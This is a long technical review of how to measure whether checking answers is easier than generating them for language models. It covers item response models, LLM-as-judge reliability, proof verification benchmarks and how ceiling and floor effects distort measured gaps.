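*On Varying Item Difficulty by Changing the Response Format* (Hohensinn and Kubinger, 2009) analysed a mathematics test that 3,143 Austrian eighth-graders took in 2008. Twelve of the questions each appeared in two of three formats: writing a number in a grid, choosing the one correct option out of six, or marking both correct options out of five. Different pupils answered the two versions of a question, which appeared at nearly the same place in their booklets.

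The analysis splits each item's difficulty into a part for the question and a part for the format:

log-odds of success = ability − question difficulty − format difficulty

Hohensinn and Kubinger first tested whether the Rasch model held across groups defined by score, gender, mother tongue and region. They removed two badly fitting items from the 31, which left ten pairs. The model that split difficulty into question and format still failed its first test. One pair caused the failure, because its two "different" correct options were the same number, written as a fraction and as a division. The model fitted once they stopped assuming that the two versions of that question differed in difficulty only because of their format.

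Marking two correct options made a question 0.35 units harder than choosing one out of six, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 41%. Writing the answer made a question 0.13 units harder, but the confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.51 and only three pairs tested this directly. The model has no guessing parameter, so lucky guesses on the multiple-choice items could account for some of the difference.

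The effect of the format also varied with the wrong options. On one question, 41.7% of the pupils who had to write an answer gave the same wrong number, and 20.6% gave the right one. The multiple-choice version included that wrong number as an option, and the two versions were about equally hard. On a question with no common mistake, the written version tended to be harder. Three questions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that b(G) − b(V) depends on the wrong answers the experimenter supplies.

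Hohensinn and Kubinger concluded that the formats measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty. Rodriguez's 2003 meta-analysis of 67 studies supports this conclusion. When both formats used the same question, the correlation between people's scores, corrected for measurement error, was typically close to 1.

A high correlation means that people keep roughly the same rank order, even if everyone does worse in one format. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, found this with general-knowledge questions. In their first experiment, with 142 adults and 72 questions, open questions were clearly harder than multiple-choice ones, by amounts that varied slightly from question to question. In the second, they found no sign that the format changed which ability the test measured.

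There are exceptions. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), 199 eighth-graders took the same items in three formats. The formats were equivalent for mathematical reasoning, but written answers measured something different in verbal comprehension. In *Multiple-choice versus open-ended response formats of reading test items*, Rauch and Hartig (2010) found that a model with an extra ability for open questions fitted the results of 8,523 German pupils better than one without it. Their two formats used different questions, so the difference in content may explain the extra ability.

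*Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* uses several years of results from university economics courses. The part of students' written scores that their multiple-choice scores could not explain predicted how they did in a later exam and in other courses. Scores on two formats can therefore be highly correlated and still differ in a way that matters.

### Models that check without being able to solve

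A single ability may also be a better approximation for people than for language models, because people usually learn solving and checking together, while an engineer can train a model to do only one of them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. It did so accurately on networks for which it could not produce a single correct route. They took the model's verdict on a route from how much training had changed the probability it gave that route. A correct route's probability can rise enough to separate it from an incorrect one and still be close to zero.

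This result alone doesn't rule out a single ability, because the fit could assign extremely high difficulty to solving and low difficulty to checking. Ruling it out requires two models, one better at solving and the other better at checking. The Qwen scores from Zhou and colleagues are only partial evidence of this. Qwen3-32B led Qwen2.5-72B by about 0.8 units in solving and had no lead in checking, but low discrimination in the checking items or errors in the answer key could also explain that.

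Researchers can allow for several abilities by giving each model several ability scores instead of one, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) does. They then have to decide how the abilities combine. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes compensatory abilities, where strength in one makes up for weakness in another, from non-compensatory ones, where it doesn't. Verification may involve both kinds. A verifier can catch a wrong answer by solving the question again or by spotting a contradiction, so those skills compensate for each other. But mathematical skill can't make up for losing track of the argument in a ten-page answer.

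### An audit with 114 language models

The largest relevant fit comes from Land and Bikel's audit, which collected responses from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. In four benchmarks, the model picks the best of several responses to a user. The other three are exam-style multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics. The fit therefore puts judging responses and choosing exam answers on one ability scale, but it includes no free generation.

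Their purpose was to find errors in the answer keys. They used a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit, d, to the chance of success:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the fit is better with d set to 0, stronger models disagree with the key more often than weaker ones, which suggests the key is wrong. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those where either response was defensible, 95% had the wrong key. GPT-5.4 made those judgements after reading other models' arguments for each side, so the judgements may reflect the models' biases.

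The audit offers some support for a common scale. Land and Bikel hid a random tenth of the responses, fitted the item response model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The prediction error, on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when using only each item's average success rate. A model's overall ability therefore helps to predict its success on particular items. The test doesn't show whether two abilities would predict better.

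The six reward models in the audit, which score responses instead of writing them, give some reason to think they might. Compared with their own average, their ability was higher on the preference benchmarks and lower on the factual ones, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all 114 models. The differences are modest, and they could come from the subject matter as well as the kind of judgement, because the preference benchmarks also cover different material, including chat and safety.

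Several of the audit's practical problems would be worse in a comparison of solving and checking. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every model except the reward models gave the same answer, because such items provide no information about differences between models. Most were items that every model got right. In a study of the generation–verification gap, checking has the greatest advantage on questions that every model can check but only some can solve, so dropping those questions would understate the advantage.

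The guessing floor is harder to set than the worked example suggests. Fixing it at the chance level in the final item fits hurt Land and Bikel's error detection more than any other restriction they tried. Estimating it is also difficult, because lowering both the floor and the difficulty can leave the scores nearly unchanged. For test-takers with abilities between 0 and 3, an item with a floor of 50% and a difficulty of 0 gives scores within 2 percentage points of one with a floor of 30% and a difficulty of −0.6. Telling the two apart on a single item would take thousands of models.

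Guessing also makes each verification item less informative. When ability equals difficulty, a two-option item with a 50% floor carries a third as much information about ability as an open question with the same discrimination. The ratio falls to about a twentieth when ability is three units below difficulty. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found a related pattern in an international reading assessment, where multiple-choice items were more precise for average readers and written items were more precise for weak and strong readers.

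The precision of an estimate for a single question therefore depends heavily on the number of models. Suppose each model gives one response per item, all abilities are known and match the item's difficulty, and the floor is exactly 50%. With 114 models, the 95% confidence interval for b(G) − b(V) on one question is still about ±0.7. With 15 models it is about ±2, wide enough to include both a large advantage and a large disadvantage for checking. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more precise, so the method suits whole tests better than single questions.

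Land and Bikel measured the effect of using fewer models on their own task. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had the wrong answer key. That share fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

Adding near-copies of the same model doesn't help much. The formulas assume that, once ability and difficulty are accounted for, one model's mistake on an item doesn't help predict another's. Models with shared training data break this assumption. Land and Bikel excluded pairs whose right and wrong responses correlated at 0.8 or more, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they acknowledge that the effective number of independent test-takers was below 114. If most of the models share a weakness, the items it affects will get high difficulty estimates.

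Item response models also assume that success rises with ability, but plausible wrong answers can reverse this relationship. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the audit flagged six of 165 items even though experts had written and checked the answers. Weak language models had answered these items almost at random, while stronger ones had converged on the same tempting wrong option. Researchers who make candidate answers more convincing so that verification isn't too easy may create more items like these.

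### Judges and the wording of their instructions

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used these methods to test whether a model judge rates the same text consistently when its instructions change slightly, not to measure the judge's ability. The text takes the place of the test-taker, and its quality takes the place of ability. Four versions of the instructions serve as items: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms.

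Because the judges give ratings instead of right or wrong responses, Choi and colleagues used the graded response model:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b(k))))

Each version of the instructions has its own discrimination and its own threshold b(k) for each rating level k. The researchers fitted the model separately to each of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, dialogue, answers to users and generated images.

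They looked for a reliability of at least 0.7 and less than 10% variation between versions in how tightly texts with the same rating clustered in quality. No judge met both standards on every criterion. For whether a line of dialogue was understandable, reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. For images, reliability was at least 0.80, but small changes in wording had a much larger effect. Clearer instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural dialogue sounded, detailed definitions and a request to reason step by step cut the variation from 28% to 1%.

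A verification item's difficulty may therefore depend partly on the instructions. A researcher who estimates b(V) with one prompt can't assume that the estimate will hold for another, and a poor prompt could make a model look worse at checking than it is.

High reliability in this study means only that a judge is consistent. All four versions go to the same judge, so if it favours long summaries, it will do so in every version, and the fitted estimates of quality will include that bias. Choi and colleagues leave such biases to future work on differential item functioning.

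The missing zero is a problem here too. Choi and colleagues set the scale for each judge by assuming that text quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then compare the judges' quality scores with those from human ratings, and suggest that some differences could reveal a lenient or strict judge. But if a judge rated every text one point higher than people did, its quality scores would match theirs, because only its thresholds would shift.

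### No joint fit so far

No published study appears to have fitted free generation and verification of the same questions in one item response model. Davidson and colleagues track generation and verification of the same facts as a model first learns them, is later edited and continues training, and they treat the two as separable capabilities. They correct the scores for guessing but don't estimate item difficulties. Land and Bikel have data from enough models to estimate difficulties, but the data don't include written answers.

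Zhou and colleagues' data suit a joint fit because 15 models both solved and checked answers to the same 4,444 questions. The 64 sampled answers per question would give precise pass rates for each model, but they wouldn't make up for the small number of models. The fit could test whether two abilities predict held-out responses better than one. If one ability predicted just as well, b(G) − b(V) would be a reasonable measure of how much easier checking is. If two abilities predicted clearly better, the fit could still show which models were relatively good at checking, but the size of the average gap would depend on the choice of anchors.

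## Whether a question that is hard to solve is hard to check

Pairing questions and sorting them into bands by pass rate both assume that questions that are harder to solve are also harder to check. But the difficulty of checking may depend on both the question and the candidate answer. If so, matching the questions well doesn't guarantee that the items will match in difficulty.

### What logic can settle

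Chandak and colleagues compare the tasks by imagining oracles, devices that perform one task without error. If an oracle for one task can also do another, the first task is at least as hard as the second.

Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is no harder than verifying answers, because a perfect verifier can check each option and pick the one that passes. But being able to choose doesn't guarantee being able to verify, since choosing relies on one of the options being correct, and a verifier may be given only a single wrong answer.

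When a question has only one correct answer, a generation oracle can verify a candidate by producing that answer and comparing the two. A verification oracle can find the answer only by testing candidates one at a time, and the number of tests can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Chandak and colleagues conclude that generation is the harder task here, provided that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently.

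Generating an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. If a tenth of all possible answers are correct, random guessing takes ten attempts on average to find one. Chandak and colleagues give the example of writing down two non-isomorphic graphs. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Writing down a non-isomorphic pair is trivial, because any two graphs with different numbers of lines are non-isomorphic. Checking whether an arbitrary pair is non-isomorphic can take much more work.

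They call that decision NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has shown that it is that hard. According to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026), graph isomorphism is not known to be among the hardest problems in NP or to have a polynomial-time algorithm. *Parallel Algorithms for Group Isomorphism via Code Equivalence* (2026) cites considerable evidence that it is not among the hardest. The example still works, because it only requires checking to be harder than producing an answer.

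A question with many correct answers can still be easy to check. Half of all whole numbers are correct answers to "Generate an odd number", and you can check any answer by looking at its last digit.

The graph example also shows that the difficulty of checking depends heavily on the candidate, even when the question is the same and equally easy to answer. If one graph has five lines and the other has seven, a verifier only has to count them, but counting doesn't help if both graphs have 50 points with three lines at each.

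A solution can be found long before anyone proves it is the best one. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm the route's length, but proving that no shorter one existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

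These arguments concern perfect devices, so real models' scores don't follow from them. On MMLU-Pro and hard mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models of various sizes did much better at choosing an answer than at verifying or generating one, and that their verification and generation scores were close. Those two scores were close partly because of the strict scoring described earlier, in which a model fails the whole question if it misjudges one option. With ten options and independent mistakes, a model that judged 95% of options correctly would score about 60%.

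### Checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of difficult mathematics, appears to offer direct evidence that checking is easier. The researchers took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and other competitions, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. After filtering, 200 solutions remained, with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, spent more than 500 hours grading them. They marked 1,080 steps (58%) as correct and 780 as wrong. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, even if its own reasoning was sound.

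When the three models judged their own solutions, they consistently agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps (the verification rate) than they had written correctly (the solve rate). *Hard2Verify* describes this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

But a verifier can match the solve rate by accepting every step, and it exceeds that rate if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The benchmark's results for all 1,860 steps show that this takes little skill. The table gives percentages, with agreement calculated from the two published rates.

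| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement with annotators | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 58.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 63.0 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 74.9 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 86.5 |

Llama misses nine out of ten wrong steps but still scores above the 58.1% solve rate, because it rejects 79 wrong steps and only 17 correct ones.

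When most solutions are wrong, a verifier's accuracy can exceed the solve rate even if it reads none of them. The published rates for whole solutions imply that 42 of the 200 were correct from start to finish, a solve rate of 21%. A verifier that rejected every solution would agree with the annotators on 79% of them.

Strict grading can also inflate the verification rate. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on the mistake. Strict grading counts only the first three steps as correct, so the solve rate is 30%. A verifier that notices the mistake one step late and rejects everything from step 5 on scores 90%, even though it missed the original error and its six rejections all follow from noticing one problem.

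The strongest models can check this kind of work. GPT-5 rejected 79% of the wrong steps and accepted 94% of the correct ones, though these figures don't show that checking a proof is easier than writing one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a more informative score on the same benchmark, reporting recall, the share of wrong steps that a verifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong. A verifier that accepts every step has a recall of zero, and one that rejects every step has a precision of only 42%.

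*Hard2Verify* also contains evidence against its optimistic view. Weak verifiers accepted nearly everything, and models that were better at solving hard mathematics were generally better verifiers, so checking may require some ability to solve. However, this comparison between models doesn't show whether harder questions are harder to check. The best solvers could be the best verifiers even if the hardest questions had answers that were easy to check.

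How hard a solution is to check seems to depend on the solution itself as well as the question. All three verifiers caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, and GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with Gemini's, even though the three models answered the same problems, apart from those lost in filtering. Problem difficulty may still explain part of this difference. Claude got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, so some of its errors probably come from easier problems that the other two solved.

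The instructions also affected checking accuracy, and a question's pass rate can't capture that effect. gpt-oss-20B's balanced accuracy was 46% when it had to name the first wrong step directly, and 66% when it judged every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected.

### Difficulty on the judging side

A more direct approach is to estimate how hard each candidate answer is to judge. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, grade students' short answers to science questions from two datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Given the question and a reference answer, each model assigned the student's answer one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct".

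The researchers extended the Rasch model, treating each student answer as an item:

log-odds of a correct grade = grader's ability − answer's difficulty + grader's offset for the question

The offset allows for a grader that is unusually good or bad at one question. It averages zero across graders, so the difficulty of a question's answers includes anything that makes them hard for all graders.

The difficulty estimates were fairly stable. When the researchers split the graders into random halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.79 in both datasets. Answers tended to be harder to grade when their meaning was further from that of the reference answer or other students' answers. The strongest of these correlations was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in difficulty. Answer length hardly mattered.

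Grading accuracy fell steeply on the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers, to 16.6% for Gemma-3-12B and 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of that fall results from how difficulty was defined, because the same graders' mistakes determined which answers counted as hard.

These results support treating each answer as an item with its own difficulty. They don't show how much of that difficulty comes from the question, but the difficulty estimates could be used to find out. If the estimates varied about as much among answers to one question as across the whole dataset, the question would matter little. The graders also had a reference answer, so they could check answers to questions they couldn't solve. Solving difficulty is likely to be a poor proxy for checking difficulty when the verifier has a reference answer, but it may work better without one.

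A later study by the same group asked whether people and models find the same things hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. Eight people and 17 open-weight models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted this model to the human and model ratings separately:

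log-odds of rating c+1 rather than c = summary's quality − rater's severity − criterion's severity − threshold for c

Residual hardness is the average distance between the actual ratings and those the fit predicted. It was measured for each summary on each criterion, giving 6,400 units.

People and models agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.372, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.145. The contrast was sharper between the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, whose rank correlation was 0.688 on quality and 0.092 on hardness.

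The main comparison between quality and hardness is somewhat unfair, because each human quality estimate uses 32 ratings (eight people on four criteria) and each hardness estimate uses only eight, and noisier estimates tend to have lower correlations. When the researchers averaged hardness over the four criteria, so that both measures used 32 ratings, the correlation for hardness rose to 0.283. The rank correlation was still only 0.176, compared with 0.371 for quality, so the number of ratings probably explains only part of the difference.

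Residual hardness is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a summary is well written but gets a name wrong, and every rater gives it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. The fit gives each summary only one quality score, so it predicts ratings between the two. The summary therefore gets a high hardness score on both criteria, even though nobody found it hard to judge.

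The mismatch between models and people depended heavily on the criterion. A judgement counted as hard for either group if its hardness was above that group's median. By this measure, 75% of consistency judgements were hard for models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of coherence judgements. Checking whether an article supports every claim in a summary may be particularly hard for small models.

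The study has no measure of how hard each article was to summarise, so it doesn't test whether solving difficulty can stand in for checking difficulty. Its results do mean that researchers can't safely match checking items for models by how hard people find them, and that one difficulty rating per answer may not be enough when verifiers judge the answer on several criteria.

### Verifiers that solve the question again

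The best argument for using solving difficulty anyway is that many verifiers check an answer by solving the question themselves, as Zhou and colleagues observed with GPT-4o. If verifiers did nothing else, a question hard to solve would also be hard to check.

Suppose a verifier solves each question afresh and accepts a candidate only if it matches the new answer. For a question with one correct answer:

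true positive rate = p

true negative rate = 1 − q

Here p is the verifier's pass rate on the question, and q is the chance that its fresh attempt reaches the same wrong answer as the candidate. Since q can't be larger than 1 − p, balanced accuracy lies between p and (1 + p)/2.

With a pass rate of 95%, that range is 95% to 97.5%, so the choice of wrong answer barely matters. With a pass rate of 40%, it is 40% to 70%. A random wrong number would put the verifier near the top of that range, while a mistake the verifier usually makes itself would put it near the bottom. Even for a verifier that only re-solves the question, the pass rate therefore determines checking difficulty less precisely on hard questions than on easy ones.

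This account fits part of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that easier questions raise only the true positive rate, and this also holds when they calculate the rates question by question. The pass rate therefore looks like a reasonable guide to how often a verifier will accept correct answers, but a poor guide to how often it will catch errors.

Lu and colleagues report that verification accuracy generally rises with solving accuracy across their nine benchmarks, which seems to support the argument more broadly. But they used plain accuracy for this comparison, and a verifier that accepts every answer scores higher on benchmarks where more answers are correct. Some of the correlation could therefore appear even if the verifier checked nothing.

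Re-solving the problem doesn't explain how verifiers fail on proofs. A weak model that solved each problem again would usually reach a different result and reject correct work. The weak models in *Hard2Verify* instead accepted almost every step. Comparing two proofs is also much harder than comparing two numbers, because correct proofs of the same theorem can look nothing alike. Solving difficulty is probably a better stand-in for checking difficulty on questions with short answers than on long arguments.

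### A design that would separate the two

Researchers would have to vary the question and the candidate answer independently to find out how much of the difficulty of checking comes from the question. West and colleagues made wrong options harder to spot, and Zhou and colleagues varied question difficulty and the strength of the generator. No published study appears to have crossed question difficulty with both the source and the subtlety of the errors.

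Such an experiment might use 240 questions, 80 each from easy, medium and hard bands. Every question would have candidate answers from three sources: the verifier itself, a model from another family, and people. Each source would supply one correct answer, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error. That makes nine answers per question and 2,160 verdicts per verifier.

The competing explanations predict different results. The figures below are invented, and the last row uses assumed pass rates of 95% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones.

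| What determines checking difficulty | Easy question, obvious error rejected | Easy question, subtle error rejected | Hard question, obvious error rejected | Hard question, subtle error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the candidate answer | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Re-solving and comparing | 100% | 95% | 100% | 55% |

The researchers would need to define subtlety without using the verdicts of the models under test, or the comparison would be circular. For short answers, they could treat an answer of the wrong kind as the obvious error and the most common mistake made by a separate group of models as the subtle one. Proofs need a different scale. A slip that contradicts the next line is fairly easy to notice, but *Hard2Verify* describes subtler errors that a verifier accepted, such as a proof that established a claim for one value and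 then used it for all values, and another that left out a case.

Planting errors would give researchers control over them, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. For this reason, *Hard2Verify* used only mistakes that models had made unprompted. But natural errors are scarce on easy questions. A model with a pass rate of 95% produces only about three wrong answers in 64 attempts, and these may not include both an obvious error and a subtle one. A sensible compromise would be to use natural errors where possible, plant errors in the remaining cells, and include both kinds in some cells to see whether verifiers treat them differently.

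When researchers vary the source, they also need to be careful about what counts as a failure. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests model judges on mathematics solutions by real students and uses 224 model-written solutions as a control. In two of its example cases, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too high a mark. Researchers should record whether the verifier found the error as well as its verdict, because otherwise lenient marking could make an error seem harder to detect than it was.

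They could then fit the verdicts on wrong answers with a version of the grading model:

log-odds of a correct verdict = verifier's ability − question's difficulty − candidate's difficulty

A question's difficulty here means the part of the checking difficulty that all its candidate answers share. If this explains most of the variation between items and closely tracks the pass rate in fresh attempts, matching questions by pass-rate band is enough. If most of the variation is among candidates for the same question, researchers also have to match the candidates. Under the re-solving pattern, pass-rate bands would be enough for easy questions, but for hard ones researchers would also have to match how often the verifier makes the same mistake as the candidate answer.

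## How ceilings and floors create gaps and hide them

Even if a researcher perfectly matched the questions and candidate answers in two domains, the measured gap would still depend on how hard the items were. When a model solves nearly every question or almost none, a good verifier and a useless one can produce almost the same gap.

### Choosing between two answers

The effect is easiest to calculate for the measure Saunders and colleagues used, in which a model writes two answers and picks one. Let p be the pass rate on a question and a the model's accuracy on mixed pairs, which contain one correct answer and one wrong one. Both answers are correct with probability p², and the pick is then correct whatever the model does. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the model picks correctly in a share a of those cases. Subtracting the pass rate leaves the gain from selection:

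gain = p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

The factor 2a − 1 is 0 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the pass rate and is largest at 50%. If a is 80%, the gain is 15 points at a pass rate of 50% but only 2.9 points at 95% or 5%, although the verifier is equally good in all three cases. At 0% the gain disappears, which is why Saunders and colleagues found no gap on tasks their models couldn't do at all.

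In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) derive the same expression for one round of a knockout tournament between candidate answers. Their proof assumes that the model does better than guessing on every mixed pair, which they admit is restrictive.

The number of candidates can change which domain seems to have the larger gap. Suppose a is 80% throughout, and the pass rate is 90% in one domain and 5% in another. With two candidates, selection adds 5.4 points in the first domain and 2.9 in the second. With eight candidates and three rounds, it adds about 9 points in the first and 14 in the second.

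The gain depends on how often pairs are mixed, so a test's average pass rate isn't enough to predict it. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, but no pair is ever mixed and no verifier can produce a gain. Real tests can be partly like this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% pass rate on 128 MATH problems. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at one would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Under the measured pass rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

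If the problems were all equally difficult, choosing between two answers with 80% accuracy would also raise the score by 11.8 points. If those 44 problems contribute almost nothing, the gain can't be much above 9.5 points.

### Dividing by headroom

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction for the ceiling. (A different Song and colleagues compared question formats.) To find out when a model can improve by training on its own filtered answers, they drew 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each answer once. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that passed minus the accuracy of all the answers.

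They argue that this raw gap is misleading when a model is already very accurate. At 99% accuracy, the gap can't exceed 1 point, and the few remaining errors are probably subtle, so even a small gain may require a very strong verifier. They therefore also calculate a relative gap by dividing each question's gap by the room left for improvement on that question, then averaging over the questions.

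The correction changed their main finding. They tested seven families of base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, on school and competition mathematics. When the models reasoned in writing and then scored each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The raw gap showed no such trend. The pattern was less reliable in instruction-trained models. Of the three families tested, only Llama-2-Chat followed it, and that family had just three models.

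Dividing by headroom doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty, however. For a choice between two answers, the relative gap on a question is:

p(1 − p)(2a − 1) / (1 − p) = p(2a − 1)

When a is 80%, the relative gap is 3% at a pass rate of 5%, 30% at 50% and 57% at 95%. The correction compensates for the ceiling but not for the floor, so the same verifier looks better as the model gets better at solving. Larger models usually solve more questions, so their relative gaps would tend to grow even if the models were no better at checking.

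A more suitable denominator is p(1 − p), the gain a perfect verifier would get from the same pairs. Dividing by it leaves 2a − 1, which depends only on accuracy on mixed pairs. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model gained 9 points by choosing correctly in 24 of 30 mixed pairs, and a perfect verifier would have gained 15. The ratio is 60%, which equals 2a − 1 at an accuracy of 80%.

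The relative gap can also give absurd values on individual questions, because it can't exceed 100% but has no comparable lower limit. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 127 of 128 attempts and its filter keeps only the wrong answer. Accuracy falls by 99 points where the headroom was 0.8 points, so the relative gap is −12,700%. Something like this may explain a strange result for Llama-3 70B on 288 Sudoku puzzles, where the raw gap was −0.8 points and the relative gap was −36%, since one such puzzle would be enough to produce a relative gap that low.

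### What filtering does to the odds

For filters, log-odds provide a better scale. Suppose a filter accepts a share t of the correct answers to a question and a share f of the wrong ones. In Iyengar's analysis, the accuracy of the accepted answers is:

accuracy after filtering = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Dividing the accepted correct answers by the accepted wrong ones gives the odds:

odds after filtering = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

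A filter that accepts a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, whatever the pass rate, so it shifts the log-odds by a constant. For example, a filter that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, which raises the log-odds by 1.1.

| Pass rate | Gain from choosing between two answers, a = 80% | Share of headroom | Gain from a filter that triples the odds | Share of headroom | Filter's shift in log-odds |
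|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 points | 3% | 8.6 points | 9% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 15 points | 30% | 25 points | 50% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2.9 points | 57% | 3.3 points | 66% | 1.1 |

The same filter looks seven times as effective at a pass rate of 95% as at 5% when its gain is measured as a share of the headroom. Choosing between two answers shifts the log-odds by about 0.5 to 0.9 across these pass rates. That shift isn't constant, but it varies much less than the raw gain, which varies fivefold.

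The log-odds scale helps separate better solving from better checking in Song and colleagues' results. The table covers the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K after filtering out answers that the model scored below 8. The log-odds shifts are calculated from the published accuracies and gaps.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Raw gap | Relative gap | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | 0.00 |
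| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 0.04 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 0.07 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 0.13 |

Between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 20 points and the relative gap grew by about a fifth, but the shift in log-odds hardly changed. The largest model improved on both measures. Better solving therefore seems to account for some of the growth in the relative gap, and better checking for the rest. These shifts are approximate because they come from averages, and questions that a model always or never solves pull them towards zero.

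Song and colleagues also found that, with the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger, and they concluded that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. Reduced headroom could also explain some of this shrinkage, because Qwen-2's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 49% at 1.5 billion parameters to 82% at 72 billion, which by itself would cut p(1 − p) by two-fifths. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion because they directly measured how often verifiers rejected each generator's wrong answers.

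The constant shift also assumes that a filter's error rates stay the same as the pass rate changes, but they often don't. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that verifiers wrongly accepted more answers from more capable generators. In that case the log-odds shift would correctly shrink, because the filter is worse at judging those answers.

The log-odds scale can exaggerate small gaps when accuracy is near zero. Llama-2 70B solved 0.86% of the Sudoku attempts, and none of the answers it kept were correct. The raw gap is less than 1 percentage point, but the shift in log-odds is minus infinity. A few lucky answers can decide the result in this range.

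The formula applies to one question at a time, but Lu and colleagues calculate verifier gain by pooling the accepted answers across a whole benchmark. Suppose again that a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, and that its filter accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points. But if the model kept answering each question until the filter accepted an answer, it would still get only half the questions right.

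Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain with the results of this kind of repeated sampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs, using up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted well which pairs would benefit more. But a strong correlation doesn't show that the predicted and actual gains were the same size, and they could differ greatly on a benchmark with many unmixed questions.

### Tasks without a measured gain

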